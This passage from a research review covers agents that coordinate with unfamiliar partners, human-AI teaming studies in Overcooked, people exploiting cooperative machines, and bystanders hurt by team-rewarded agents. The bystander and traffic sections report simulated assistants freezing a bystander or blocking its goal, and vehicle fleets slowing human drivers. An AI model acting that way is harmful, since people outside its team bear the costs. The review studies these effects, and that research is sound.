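The ordinary population methods helped a little in the four-goal game, while state blocking nearly closed the gap. Agents trained with state blocking needed practice both with blocked partners and in self-play. Their score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38 without blocked partners and to 69 without self-play.

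The comparison somewhat favours state blocking, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment. The partners in the table also came from other runs of the same method, so each method had different partners, and some may have been easier to work with. However, the researchers report that state blocking also did best with partners trained by other methods.

### Learning about a partner during play

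In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to adapt using its memory of recent games. They first create partners with hidden preferences by rewarding them for particular events. For each partner, they train a best response, an agent that specialises in working with that partner. They then show a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, several games between a partner and its specialist, and train it to predict what the specialist would do next. When the resulting agent plays with a stranger, its network doesn't change, but it can infer what kind of partner it has from the games it has just played.

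The training set contained 36 pairs. Wang, Chuang and colleagues tested the agent in Overcooked with 10 to 15 new partners per kitchen, playing 50 games with each. It averaged 68.8 across five kitchens, compared with 56.3 for the next best method. Most of its improvement came in the first 15 games. When the researchers replaced its partner without warning, the agent recovered within six games. It also did best in a football task where it had to attack alongside two strangers, with 2.5 goals per episode compared with 2.0 for the runner-up.

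The new method's advantage varied widely between kitchens. Older population methods did about as well in kitchens where the cooks could work separately and in a small ring-shaped kitchen. The advantage was clearest when the ring-shaped kitchen offered several recipes, where the new method earned 46 and the next best method earned 30. Averaged over all the kitchens, the new method earned only 57% of what specialists would have earned with the same partners.

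The agent's performance improved as its memory grew to five games and declined with longer memories, probably because older games no longer reflected how the partner was playing. The agent also needs several games with each stranger, so it is better suited to working with a long-term colleague than to single encounters, such as passing another car at a junction.

### Which jobs the agent takes over

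Teiletche and colleagues examined cooperators' behaviour in the kitchen as well as their scores. They prompt a language model to describe distinct styles of play, such as specialising in moving onions to the pot, and to write a program for each. A cooperator then practises with four of these programs. The researchers tested it with four partners they had specified in advance without a language model, including one that only loads the pot and one that only serves.

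The new cooperator divided its work almost evenly among loading onions, starting the pot, scooping soup and serving it, with each task making up 21% to 27% of its actions. Cooperators from self-play and Fictitious Co-Play populations never loaded an onion, because their practice partners had nearly always done so and they had learned to do the remaining tasks. Loading onions made up 68% of the CoMeDi cooperator's work.

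Practising with Fictitious Co-Play's half-trained copies didn't solve the problem, because the copies were less skilled versions of the same onion carriers. Varying the partners' roles made more difference. Cooperators that practised with only one or two styles always failed completely with at least one test partner, while those that practised with three or more did much better with their worst partner.

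The new method averaged 121 points in Overcooked, compared with 86 for CoMeDi, 63 for self-play and 41 for Fictitious Co-Play. Results varied so much between runs that its lead over CoMeDi is uncertain, and CoMeDi did much better with the two partners that only served. The older methods may also have had too little training. When Teiletche and colleagues paired each of their 20 self-play agents with itself, serving soup made up 0% of the recorded actions. Training in this kitchen lasted 4 million steps, compared with 30 million for most methods in Kang and colleagues' tests. Some of the new method's advantage may come from practice partners that could finish the task.

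### When a team has to work with strangers

In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice with strangers makes agents worse at working with their own team. Their method, N-XPlay, fills X places in a group of N with members of a frozen population and the rest with copies of the agent in training. They compared it with self-play in versions of Overcooked for two, three and five players.

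In pairs, self-play agents did better with each other, and N-XPlay agents did better with a stranger in some kitchens. In groups of five, the self-play team stayed ahead with one stranger and fell behind only when at least three of the five were strangers. Four agents that work well together can apparently do most of the cooking, whatever the fifth does. In a kitchen that required little coordination, self-play agents did well regardless of the number of strangers.

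In groups of three, agents did best with the number of strangers they had practised with, whether one or two. Abderezaei and colleagues compared self-play with the best version of N-XPlay, so a designer who doesn't know how many strangers to expect would probably see smaller gains than that comparison showed.

### How strange the strangers are

Many of the test partners are new to the agent but were produced in much the same way as its training partners. Wang, Chuang and colleagues chose their test partners from the same generated pool as their training partners, and Abderezaei and colleagues built their unseen population with much the same recipe as the one for training. An agent can do well in such tests by handling just the range of behaviour that one training procedure produces. The hand-specified partners in *PopGen* are a tougher test, but there are only four per game. A language model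 trained on text about kitchens may also generate the same roles that a researcher would specify.

Reliance on Overcooked is another weakness. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have written more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination using the game, nearly all about new partners in familiar kitchens. Scores are hard to compare across studies because the kitchens, training lengths and partners differ. Some kitchens hardly test cooperation. Kang and colleagues left one of the five standard kitchens out of their main results because most methods did well with strangers there.

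The tests also assume that everybody wants the team to succeed. Mirsky and colleagues allow teammates to have goals of their own, but only if these don't conflict with the shared task. The agent and the stranger therefore share a single score.

The hidden preferences in *CooT* cast doubt on the assumption that partners share a goal. One partner loses reward whenever it takes a dish from the dispenser. A considerate teammate would fetch the dishes itself, which might also produce more soup. But if the team could make soup faster by leaving the dishes to that partner, it would score higher by doing so, because the score counts deliveries and doesn't include the partner's preferences.

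### One faulty or hostile teammate

One missing skill in a teammate can sharply lower a team's score. Teiletche and colleagues' cooperator scored 341 points with a partner that loaded the pot and started it cooking, but only 36 with a partner that loaded the pot and never started it. With the same change in partner, self-play cooperators fell from 242 points to 12.

The cooperator could have started the pot itself. It did so nearly five times per game with partners that only served, but less than once per game with the partner that only loaded, presumably because it had learned that a partner who loads onions will finish that part of the job. These partners were designed as styles of play, not as faults, but a robot with a broken button would create the same problem, because an agent that recognises a familiar type of partner can be slow to notice how this one differs.

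Hostile teammates have received less attention. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues exclude them from their definition of the problem, and *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) lists ad hoc teams with attackers as one of several specialised topics.

Their game with zeros and ones illustrates how much damage one such teammate could do. If one trained agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win two thirds of rounds with an ordinary stranger. With a broken stranger that always chooses 1, they lose every round. Agents that noticed the fault could both choose 0 and win every round, so this predictable fault would do no harm once the team had adapted to it.

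A hostile stranger can also beat the fixed pair every time by choosing 1, but it won't keep winning if the pair adapts. The pair's best protection is for one agent to choose 0 and the other to toss a coin, which wins half the rounds whatever the stranger does. However, the pair then also wins only half the rounds with an ordinary stranger, instead of two thirds.

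## How well do team-trained agents work with human partners?

Agents that learned to cooperate by practicing only with each other usually do worse with people, even when everyone wants the same result. Practice with varied or human-like partners helps, and in studies with human participants from 2024 to 2026, the newest agents mostly outscored older ones. But people also adapt to their partners, so much of a good score may be due to the person.

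In these tests the person and the agent share one score, so researchers can't tell from that score whether the person had a worse time than the agent's results suggest, for example because they constantly had to get out of its way. Researchers need other evidence to find this out, such as ratings or counts of collisions.

### Partners and opponents

Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and Dota 2 without playing against people in training. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this works because those games are competitive, and illustrates the difference between competitive and cooperative games with two small examples.

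In the competitive game, the agent assumes that the person will choose whatever is worst for it, so it picks the move that guarantees at least 3 points. If the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff, and the agent assumes that the person will play well, so it picks the move that could earn 8. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game. Mistakes therefore help the agent when an opponent makes them but hurt it when a partner does, especially if it hasn't allowed for them.

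To test this, Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version of Overcooked that has become a standard test. A soup needs three onions and 20 time steps of cooking, and it earns the pair 20 points when a cook serves it. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. Many later studies use the same five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
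- In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to load the pots and the other to deliver soup.
- In Coordination Ring, the cooks travel around a loop and have to avoid blocking each other.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter is faster than carrying them around it, but this is not obvious.

### Self-play agents meet people

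Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others in a population that regularly replaced its weakest members with modified copies of its best. A third kind of agent practised with a clone of human players. The researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen and split them into two sets. They used one set to build the clone for training and the other to build a second clone that stood in for people in tests.

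The self-play and population agents did very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the human stand-in. The stand-in's poor play explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with it scored far higher than they did. Agents trained with the other clone came closer to that score.

The researchers then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with a clone scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than with the stand-in.

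People probably narrowed the gap by learning the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to move. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually went around in one fixed direction for each part of the job, and they kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until that person gave way.

Some habits were harder to work around. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots, so an agent would stand waiting for the person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the other.

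Tests with the clone, a model trained to imitate human players, understate how well self-play agents work with people, because the clone can't learn to step aside. Scores with real people overstate how well the agents cooperate, because they leave out the effort of the person who keeps stepping aside.

### Capture the Flag

Team-trained agents did much better with people in Capture the Flag, a game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes agents that learned from the screen image and the game's points over thousands of parallel matches, playing with and against each other on randomly generated maps. In a large tournament, they won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

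This seems to conflict with the Overcooked results, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that the capture-the-flag agents may have succeeded through individual ability rather than coordination. A player who is much better than everyone else at capturing flags can raise the team's win rate while ignoring its teammates. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination layout, even a skilled cook scores nothing if their partner is idle.

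The random maps may also have helped. Carroll and colleagues suspected that agents trained in many kitchens instead of one would have to learn more general ways of coordinating, closer to those people use. Results from 2026, described below, support this hypothesis.

### Human data or varied partners?

Designers can prepare an agent to work with people by training it with models that imitate human players or with a wide range of other artificial partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which takes the second approach. They reported that their agent did better than one trained with a model that imitated human players.

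*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, the method that rewards new practice partners for being incompatible with existing ones. Twenty-five people played in the Coordination Ring kitchen with four different agents. Only the CoMeDi agent exceeded 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and came from only one kitchen.

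Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, another online service, for 60-second games. One kitchen was Counter Circuit. The other was a version of it that also had tomatoes, where adding the wrong ingredient could ruin a soup. For each source of practice partners, they trained one agent with the original partners (for human data, a clone) and another with new partners from a generative model of them. These are the average scores with people:

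| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit, original | Counter Circuit, generated | With tomatoes, original | With tomatoes, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population and human games | not tested | 91 | not tested | 93 |

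In Counter Circuit, the best agent outscored the worst by about three soups a minute, with each soup worth 20 points. Generated partners raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, and six of those gains were statistically significant.

The results also reverse the earlier ranking. In both kitchens, the agent trained with a human clone scored at least twice as much as the one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. Human data was most useful in the kitchen with tomatoes, where players have more strategies. CoMeDi's agents did badly with people there because their practice partners never used tomatoes.

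Such a gap in training can spoil a person's plans. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent that ruined a person's attempt to make tomato soup because it had practised only with partners that made onion soup. Those partners were trained purely for points and never made tomato soup, which took more moves in that kitchen, but a person might prefer it.

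Liang and colleagues report that their best agent beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the kitchen with tomatoes. In their table of scores, its leads over the best of those methods are only about 20% and 9%, and the 9% lead could be due to chance.

### Newer agents

Four more recent studies tested new kinds of agent with people. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorts partners into types and keeps revising its guess about the person during the game. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) rewarded agents in training for making it easier for teammates to do something useful next, and for steering the team towards patterns that worked well for earlier teams. Kang and colleagues tested state blocking, and Zhang and colleagues tested their combination of varied partners and varied kitchens.

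| Study | People | Kitchens | Length of a game | Agents compared with the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 119 | three, one per person | 4 minutes | generative partners, ordinary population training |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | the standard five | 60 seconds | self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy population, partly random partners, generative partners, self-play in varied kitchens |
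| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | three | 400 steps | maximum-entropy population, generative partners |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring | 200 steps | Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy population, CoMeDi, an agent rewarded for identifying its partner, self-play in varied kitchens |

The new agent had the highest score in all five kitchens in Kang and colleagues' study. The 2025 study used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders, and the new agent scored significantly higher overall than the two agents it was compared with.

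Zhang and colleagues' agent also beat all its rivals, in kitchens it had never encountered. Four of the five rivals had trained in the kitchens where they worked with people. This is good evidence that varied environments help agents coordinate with people, though varied kitchens were only one part of the agent's training.

Part of the agent's success may come from adjusting to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the closer pot needs two more onions and the farther pot needs one. With a skilled artificial partner, the agent usually put its onion in the closer pot, which the partner could then fill. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walked to the farther pot and filled it, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The agent's internal estimate of a person's skill also loosely matched how much experience the person reported.

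Sheng and Paleja's results were more mixed. Ten people played alone with an agent, and another twenty played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. With one person, the new agent's lead was statistically significant only in Pipeline, a kitchen where ingredients pass through a long chain of steps. The new agent averaged 251 points there, compared with 217 for the maximum-entropy agent and 174 for the agent trained with generated partners. With two people, the lead was significant only in Forced Coordination, where the new agent averaged 479 points and the other two averaged 435 and 423. With ten people or pairs in each condition, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

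These scores also show that methods can rank differently in different research groups' studies. Agents trained with generated partners scored higher than those trained with the maximum-entropy population in both kitchens in Liang and colleagues' study, but lower in both of the cases above from Sheng and Paleja's. The kitchens differed, and research groups often retrain older methods for comparison with their own, so a method's lead in its inventors' study may not hold elsewhere.

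### Scores and experience

People's preference for a partner depends on more than the score they achieve together. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play the card game with a rule-based partner and a learned one. The two achieved similar scores, but people preferred the rule-based partner. A partner that follows rules written by people may be easier to understand, which matters in a game where players must interpret each other's hints.

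In Overcooked, agents with higher scores usually get better ratings, with some exceptions. Liang and colleagues' participants rated the CoMeDi agent highly in Counter Circuit, although it scored 57 and the maximum-entropy agent scored 76. In the kitchen with tomatoes, the agent trained with generated human-like partners got better ratings than the one trained with a clone, despite a slightly lower score.

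Participants' comments suggest that they cared whether the agent was predictable and whether it responded to them. One person began leaving onions on the counter to save time and noticed that the agent then started doing the same. Another complained that a Fictitious Co-Play agent "got in the way and didn't help at all." Some called the older agents' behaviour random. Liang and colleagues suspect this happened when people did something unlike anything in the agents' training.

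The 2025 study shows a similar difference between scores and ratings. Its agent outscored both rivals, but its lead in ratings for fluency and trust was significant only over the agent with ordinary population training. The ratings also come from fewer people than the headline figure of 119, because the researchers discarded data from inactive players and answers from people who failed attention checks. The published statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

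Zhang and colleagues' participants rated the new agent as more adaptive than its rivals, less frustrating and less often in the way. These ratings are useful because they cover the person's side of the partnership, which the shared score leaves out. In a study by Wang and colleagues, participants instead ranked seven agents by performance, telling them apart by the colour of their hats. Ranking forces people to choose between agents, but these participants weren't asked which partner they liked working with.

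When Sheng and Paleja's participants played in groups of three, they could compare the agent with a human teammate in the same kitchen, and they trusted the human more. Sheng and Paleja conclude that better performance alone isn't enough to close this gap in trust.

Besides asking people for ratings, Kang and colleagues counted how often the person and the agent blocked each other's movements and divided this by the number of soups delivered. Their agent had the fewest of these collisions per soup, and people also rated it highest for coordinating well as a team.

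However, the number of collisions per soup partly reflects the score. A pair that collides 12 times has three collisions per soup if it delivers four soups but only two if it delivers six, even though the person dealt with just as many collisions. The measure also doesn't record who gave way. An agent that always stepped aside could get the same result as one that always made the person step aside, so counting how often each of them backed off would show more about how the agent treats its partner.

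### Stand-ins for people

Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so researchers also test them with clones that imitate people. The results sometimes match. Kang and colleagues' agent scored highest in all five kitchens with both clones and people, and Zhang and colleagues' agent also led its rivals in both tests.

Liang and colleagues found that tests with a stand-in for a human partner can give different results from tests with people. With a stand-in, their agent that combined human games with a maximum-entropy population did no better in the end than an agent trained with a human clone. With people in Counter Circuit, it scored 91 and the clone-trained agent scored 54. An agent that has practised with one human clone can do very well with another clone made in the same way, because it has learned to exploit the habits they share. Liang and colleagues therefore did not rely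 on stand-ins to judge agents that had trained on human data.

The stand-ins are also built from very little data. Liang and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all used the human games that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019, fewer than a hundred in total. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their test stand-ins on five recorded games or fewer, which can cover only a small part of how people play.

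Those games also lack weak players, because Carroll and colleagues removed recordings in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. About half of Liang and colleagues' participants described themselves as Overcooked novices, so the people an agent meets may be much less skilled than the people whose play the stand-in was based on.

The clones are not always competent. Carroll and colleagues found that theirs sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so they added a rule that made the clones move at random after three steps in one place. Even with this rule, the clones played considerably worse than an average person in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Counter Circuit has since become one of the most popular kitchens for comparing agents, and an agent paired with a poor stand-in there could be rewarded for doing the whole job itself.

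### Short games with people who adapt

Most people in these studies met each agent only briefly. In Kang and colleagues' study, each participant played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven types of agent in each of five kitchens. This is a fair test of first impressions, but people would have weeks to get used to a household robot or an AI colleague, and it would have weeks to get used to them.

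Liang and colleagues found that participants' scores rose as they played more games, even in a short time. The researchers presented the agents in random order, which stops this learning from systematically favouring one of them. But the averages still mix people's first attempts with their later ones, and the agents may rank differently with experienced players.

Longer practice could change the rankings. A rigid self-play agent might become a good partner once a person has learned its routine. An agent that keeps adapting might improve further, or it might become harder to predict because the person is adapting at the same time. Carroll and colleagues point out that their agent couldn't learn to take advantage of human adaptation, because the clone it practised with never adapted.

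Speed also complicates the comparison, because an agent that acts faster than its human partners can score well by doing most of the work alone. Carroll and colleagues raised the same doubt about Capture the Flag. In the 2025 study, the game ran at ten steps per second, but people typically managed only three or four actions per second, so the researchers slowed the agents down to match. Sheng and Paleja instead had the game wait at every step until all the players had chosen a move.

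The participants don't represent everyone who might work with such agents. In Liang and colleagues' study, 83% were under 38. Sheng and Paleja's participants were between 20 and 35, and 23 of the 30 were men. Most of the other participants were paid online volunteers who played on their own computers and could leave at any time. People who find the controls difficult or distrust computers are probably underrepresented, and they may most need a considerate partner.

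Pay also affects whether the person shares the agent's goal. Participants in the 2025 study received $7 plus up to $3 more depending on their performance, so they had a reason to care about the score. Zhang and colleagues paid everyone $11, and Sheng and Paleja gave everyone a $10 gift card. A participant on a fixed payment may care more about exploring the kitchen or finishing quickly than about delivering soup, which may explain some of what looks like poor coordination.

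Results can also change when researchers repeat a test. Liang and colleagues published an earlier round of human results that they mark as outdated. In it, the agents trained with generated partners based on Fictitious Co-Play and on CoMeDi both scored 78 in Counter Circuit. In the later round, they scored 58 and 72 respectively. The researchers may have changed the agents or the set-up in between, but the first agent's 20-point drop is larger than many of the differences between methods that these studies report.

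Most of the recent studies compare agents as partners for people only with other agents. Carroll and colleagues also recorded the scores of human pairs, and in some kitchens people scored significantly higher with the clone-trained agent than with another person. Without this comparison, a study can't show whether even its best agent is a better or worse partner than an ordinary human stranger.

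## What happens to people whose interests differ from the team's?

People with their own payoff usually do well with an agent trained to value its partner's reward, and some exploit the agent. Bystanders have less protection. In simulations, assistants and vehicle fleets that serve only their own side often leave bystanders worse off, but researchers have hardly tested this with real people.

### Playing for separate stakes

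The most direct evidence comes from the Coins experiments by McKee and colleagues, in which people kept their own winnings. The researchers tested two selfish agents, which aimed at a social value orientation of 0°, and two prosocial ones, which aimed at 45°, close but not identical to a team reward. One agent of each kind always made its chosen move, while the other made a different move about half the time so that it would seem less competent.

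In self-play training, the selfish agents learned to take every coin. The other player lost 2 points for about half of those coins, so the agents' combined reward stayed around zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave the other player's coins alone. A person playing with a selfish agent therefore lost, on average, about 1 point for each coin the agent took.

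The researchers ran three studies with 501 people in total. The second and third added 2 points to every outcome, because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains:

| Coin taken | Taker, standard rules | Other player, standard rules | Taker, altered rules | Other player, altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker's own colour | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Other player's colour | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

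Under the altered rules, a person whose coin the agent took lost no points, only the chance to collect that coin.

In the first two studies, each person played 12 one-minute games and met all four agents. After each game they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed. People found the two prosocial agents much warmer than the two selfish ones, and preferred either prosocial agent to either selfish one. Perceived warmth and competence predicted these preferences better than the person's own score did. In the first study, they accounted for 44% of the variation, compared with 36% for the score.

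People also preferred the error-prone selfish agent to the efficient one. This can't be only because an error-prone rival takes fewer coins, since seeming competent counted against an agent even when the researchers controlled for the score.

In the third study, each person played one game with an agent and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. People were more likely to stay with an agent that had seemed warmer, but how competent it had seemed made no clear difference. Being able to leave gave these participants some protection that a pedestrian or another driver often lacks.

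### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

Some participants in Coins took advantage of the prosocial agents and felt guilty about it. One admitted stealing coins "because it was easy". Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found much less guilt. They ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people and told each participant whether the other player was a person or an AI. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so any difference came from how participants treated it.

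In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. A trusted second player either shares, for 70 points each, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Among second players, 75% shared when a person had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. The second players had expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person, so distrust doesn't explain the difference.

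At that rate, an agent that trusts people earns 24 points on average, less than the 30 it gets by stopping. If people treated it as they treat each other, it would earn about 53. An agent that learned from these encounters would stop trusting people, who would then get 30 points instead of 70 or 100. Karpus and colleagues also warn that machines may become less cooperative if they learn to expect to be exploited.

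People also cooperated less with an AI than with a person in the prisoner's dilemma (36% compared with 49%) and in Chicken (56% compared with 69%). The rates were similar in the stag hunt (80% and 86%), where a player who betrays a cooperator ends up with fewer points. This suggests that people exploited the AI for the money rather than from any particular wish to beat a machine.

McKee and colleagues point out that the guilt players felt in Coins conflicts with this picture. But Coins had no human partners for comparison, so its players may have felt less guilt than they would have toward a person. They also watched an agent leave their coins alone for a minute, whereas participants in *Algorithm exploitation* saw at most one choice by the AI before making the decision that mattered.

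Later studies show that this exploitation depends on the setting. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 56% of second players shared with an AI and 66% with a person, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At 56%, an agent would earn 39 points by trusting people, so it would benefit from continuing to trust them. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 on average, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

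Overall cooperation rates can also hide exploitation. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), people cooperated about as often with an AI (49%) as with a person (52%). But those who defected against an AI were more likely than those who defected against a person to have expected their partner to cooperate, which suggests that more of them were taking advantage of their partner and fewer were protecting themselves.

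An agent can't secure people's cooperation just by being generous. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 participants. Language models that acted fairly overcame people's tendency to cooperate less with machines, but those that acted selfishly or altruistically did not.

People cooperate much more in repeated games with conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without conversation and in 84% when they could chat before the first round. When players could chat before every round, people paired with the AI cooperated at least as much as people paired with another human. The study had no human pairs without chat, so it is unclear whether conversation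 removed a bias against machines or there was none to begin with.

The AI's willingness to retaliate may also have helped. These games lasted five rounds on average. Over five rounds, a person would get 150 points if both players always cooperated, at 30 points a round. A person who always defected would get 185 points against a partner that never retaliated, at 37 a round, but only 105 against one that retaliated from the second round on, with 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four. Agents that have practised only with cooperative teammates risk not learning to retaliate, which would let people gain more by defecting against them than by cooperating.

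### When helping one person hurts another

The people in these games could respond to what the agent did, but a bystander may not be able to. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helps one user in a space shared with a bystander. The user and the assistant are in effect a team, and the assistant's reward leaves out the bystander.

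The study measured the bystander's control as empowerment, which is the mutual information between the bystander's actions and what happens next, or roughly how much difference those actions make. Suppose a bystander in an open room steps in one of four directions, each equally likely. The four steps lead to four different places, so the bystander has 2 bits of control. If the assistant clears the user's path by pushing boxes against three sides of the bystander, three of the four steps leave the bystander in place, and control falls to about 0.8 bits. If the assistant freezes the bystander, control falls to zero.

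The bystander's loss is the difference between two totals over a whole episode:

disempowerment = control alongside a random assistant − control alongside the trained assistant

Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant chooses moves that help the user and harm the bystander so often that the harm outweighs any accidental help. For example, if four extra moves of this kind each set the bystander back by half a bit, the total loss of two bits exceeds one bit of accidental help elsewhere.

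They tested this on small grids with walls and movable boxes, using 100 random layouts for each set of abilities. Some assistants inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Others tried to increase the user's control in general. The table shows how often the bystander lost control:

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's goal | Rewarded for the user's control |
|---|---|---|
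| Push nearby boxes | 49% | 43% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 61% | 56% |
| Move any box | 58% | 31% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 96% | 27% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other kind of assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

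The rates near 50% are harder to interpret than the 96% figure. Under the paper's definition, any drop in the bystander's control counts, however small, so an assistant whose effects on the bystander were random would reduce control in about half the layouts.

Whether a bystander counts as disempowered also depends on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moved the box that blocked the way out. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant at all.

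The user and the bystander were both simple planning programs that did not adapt to the assistant. A real bystander might complain, move the box or ask for help.

### Sharing the road with a fleet

Traffic simulations come closer to testing a true team reward. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, simulated 1,000 drivers who choose between two routes each day. After 200 days, they replaced some of the drivers with a centrally controlled fleet that minimised its own total travel time. A small fleet sped up its own journeys but slowed those of the remaining human drivers, while a large fleet could benefit both groups.

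This happens because the fleet considers only the delay it causes its own vehicles. If a tenth of the vehicles on a road belong to the fleet, about nine tenths of the delay from adding another car falls on people outside it. A small fleet therefore sends all its cars down the faster route, while a large fleet spreads its cars out because crowding one route would mostly delay its own vehicles.

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, let the vehicles learn for themselves. They simulated 1,200 drivers in a small Hungarian town, replaced 377 of them with learning vehicles, and compared several rewards. These are the changes in average travel time from before the switch:

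| What each vehicle was trained to do | Vehicles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise its own time | 4.57% shorter | 0.70% longer |
| Minimise its own time and the fleet's average, equally weighted | 4.28% shorter | 0.71% longer |
| Minimise its own time and everyone's average, equally weighted | 4.21% shorter | 0.66% longer |
| Minimise everyone's average | 23.06% longer | 0.27% shorter |
| Maximise human drivers' average | 36.29% longer | 5.43% longer |

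The human drivers lost about as much when each vehicle was selfish as when the fleet shared reward. The vehicles were better at claiming the fastest routes. With the partly shared fleet reward, average travel time across all drivers fell by 0.86%, so a city that looked only at that average would miss the human drivers' loss.

The loss was also small, at 0.71%, or about 13 seconds on a half-hour commute. But it varied with where people were travelling, and some human drivers had faster journeys and others slower ones. Akman and colleagues ran each version only three times, so the tiny differences between the first three rows may be due to chance.

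Leaving people out of the reward can do more harm when a driver needs help from autonomous vehicles. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car trying to merge onto a busy highway. They split each autonomous vehicle's concern for others into "cooperation", which covers other autonomous vehicles, and "sympathy", which covers human drivers. When the vehicles had cooperation but no sympathy, a simulated human driver failed to merge in most runs. The driver needed several vehicles to help because no single one could make enough room.

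People can also suffer while vehicles are still learning. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) found that standard learning algorithms often settled on good routes slowly or not at all, even in simple cases. They warn that training in real cities could destabilise traffic.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains agents on a full team reward and then measures what happens to real people outside the team. The Coins experiments come closest, but each paired one agent with one person, who was a player and not a bystander. Karpus and colleagues studied how people treated machines that had no team and no training. The studies of bystanders and traffic measure outsiders' losses, but those outsiders are computer models.

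A better experiment would train several agents together on a team reward, then place them among people with paid tasks of their own. Some of these people would trade or compete with the agents directly, while others would only share the space. The researchers would mainly measure how much each person earns. They would compare this with what the person earns when the agents are absent, to avoid mistaking a failure to help for harm, and with what the person earns when a team of people does the agents' job, to avoid blaming the agents for ordinary crowding.

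To isolate the effect of the team reward, the researchers would also need otherwise identical agents, some trained on individual rewards and others on everyone's rewards. They would then have to check that any harm didn't come just from poor coordination with strangers.

Earnings alone would miss some of the harm, so the study should also record who gave way and which options the agents closed off. It should report results for the worst-off people as well as the average, and run long enough for people to adapt, because they may learn to avoid the agents or exploit them.

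## Do language-model agents trained to collaborate favour one another over outsiders?

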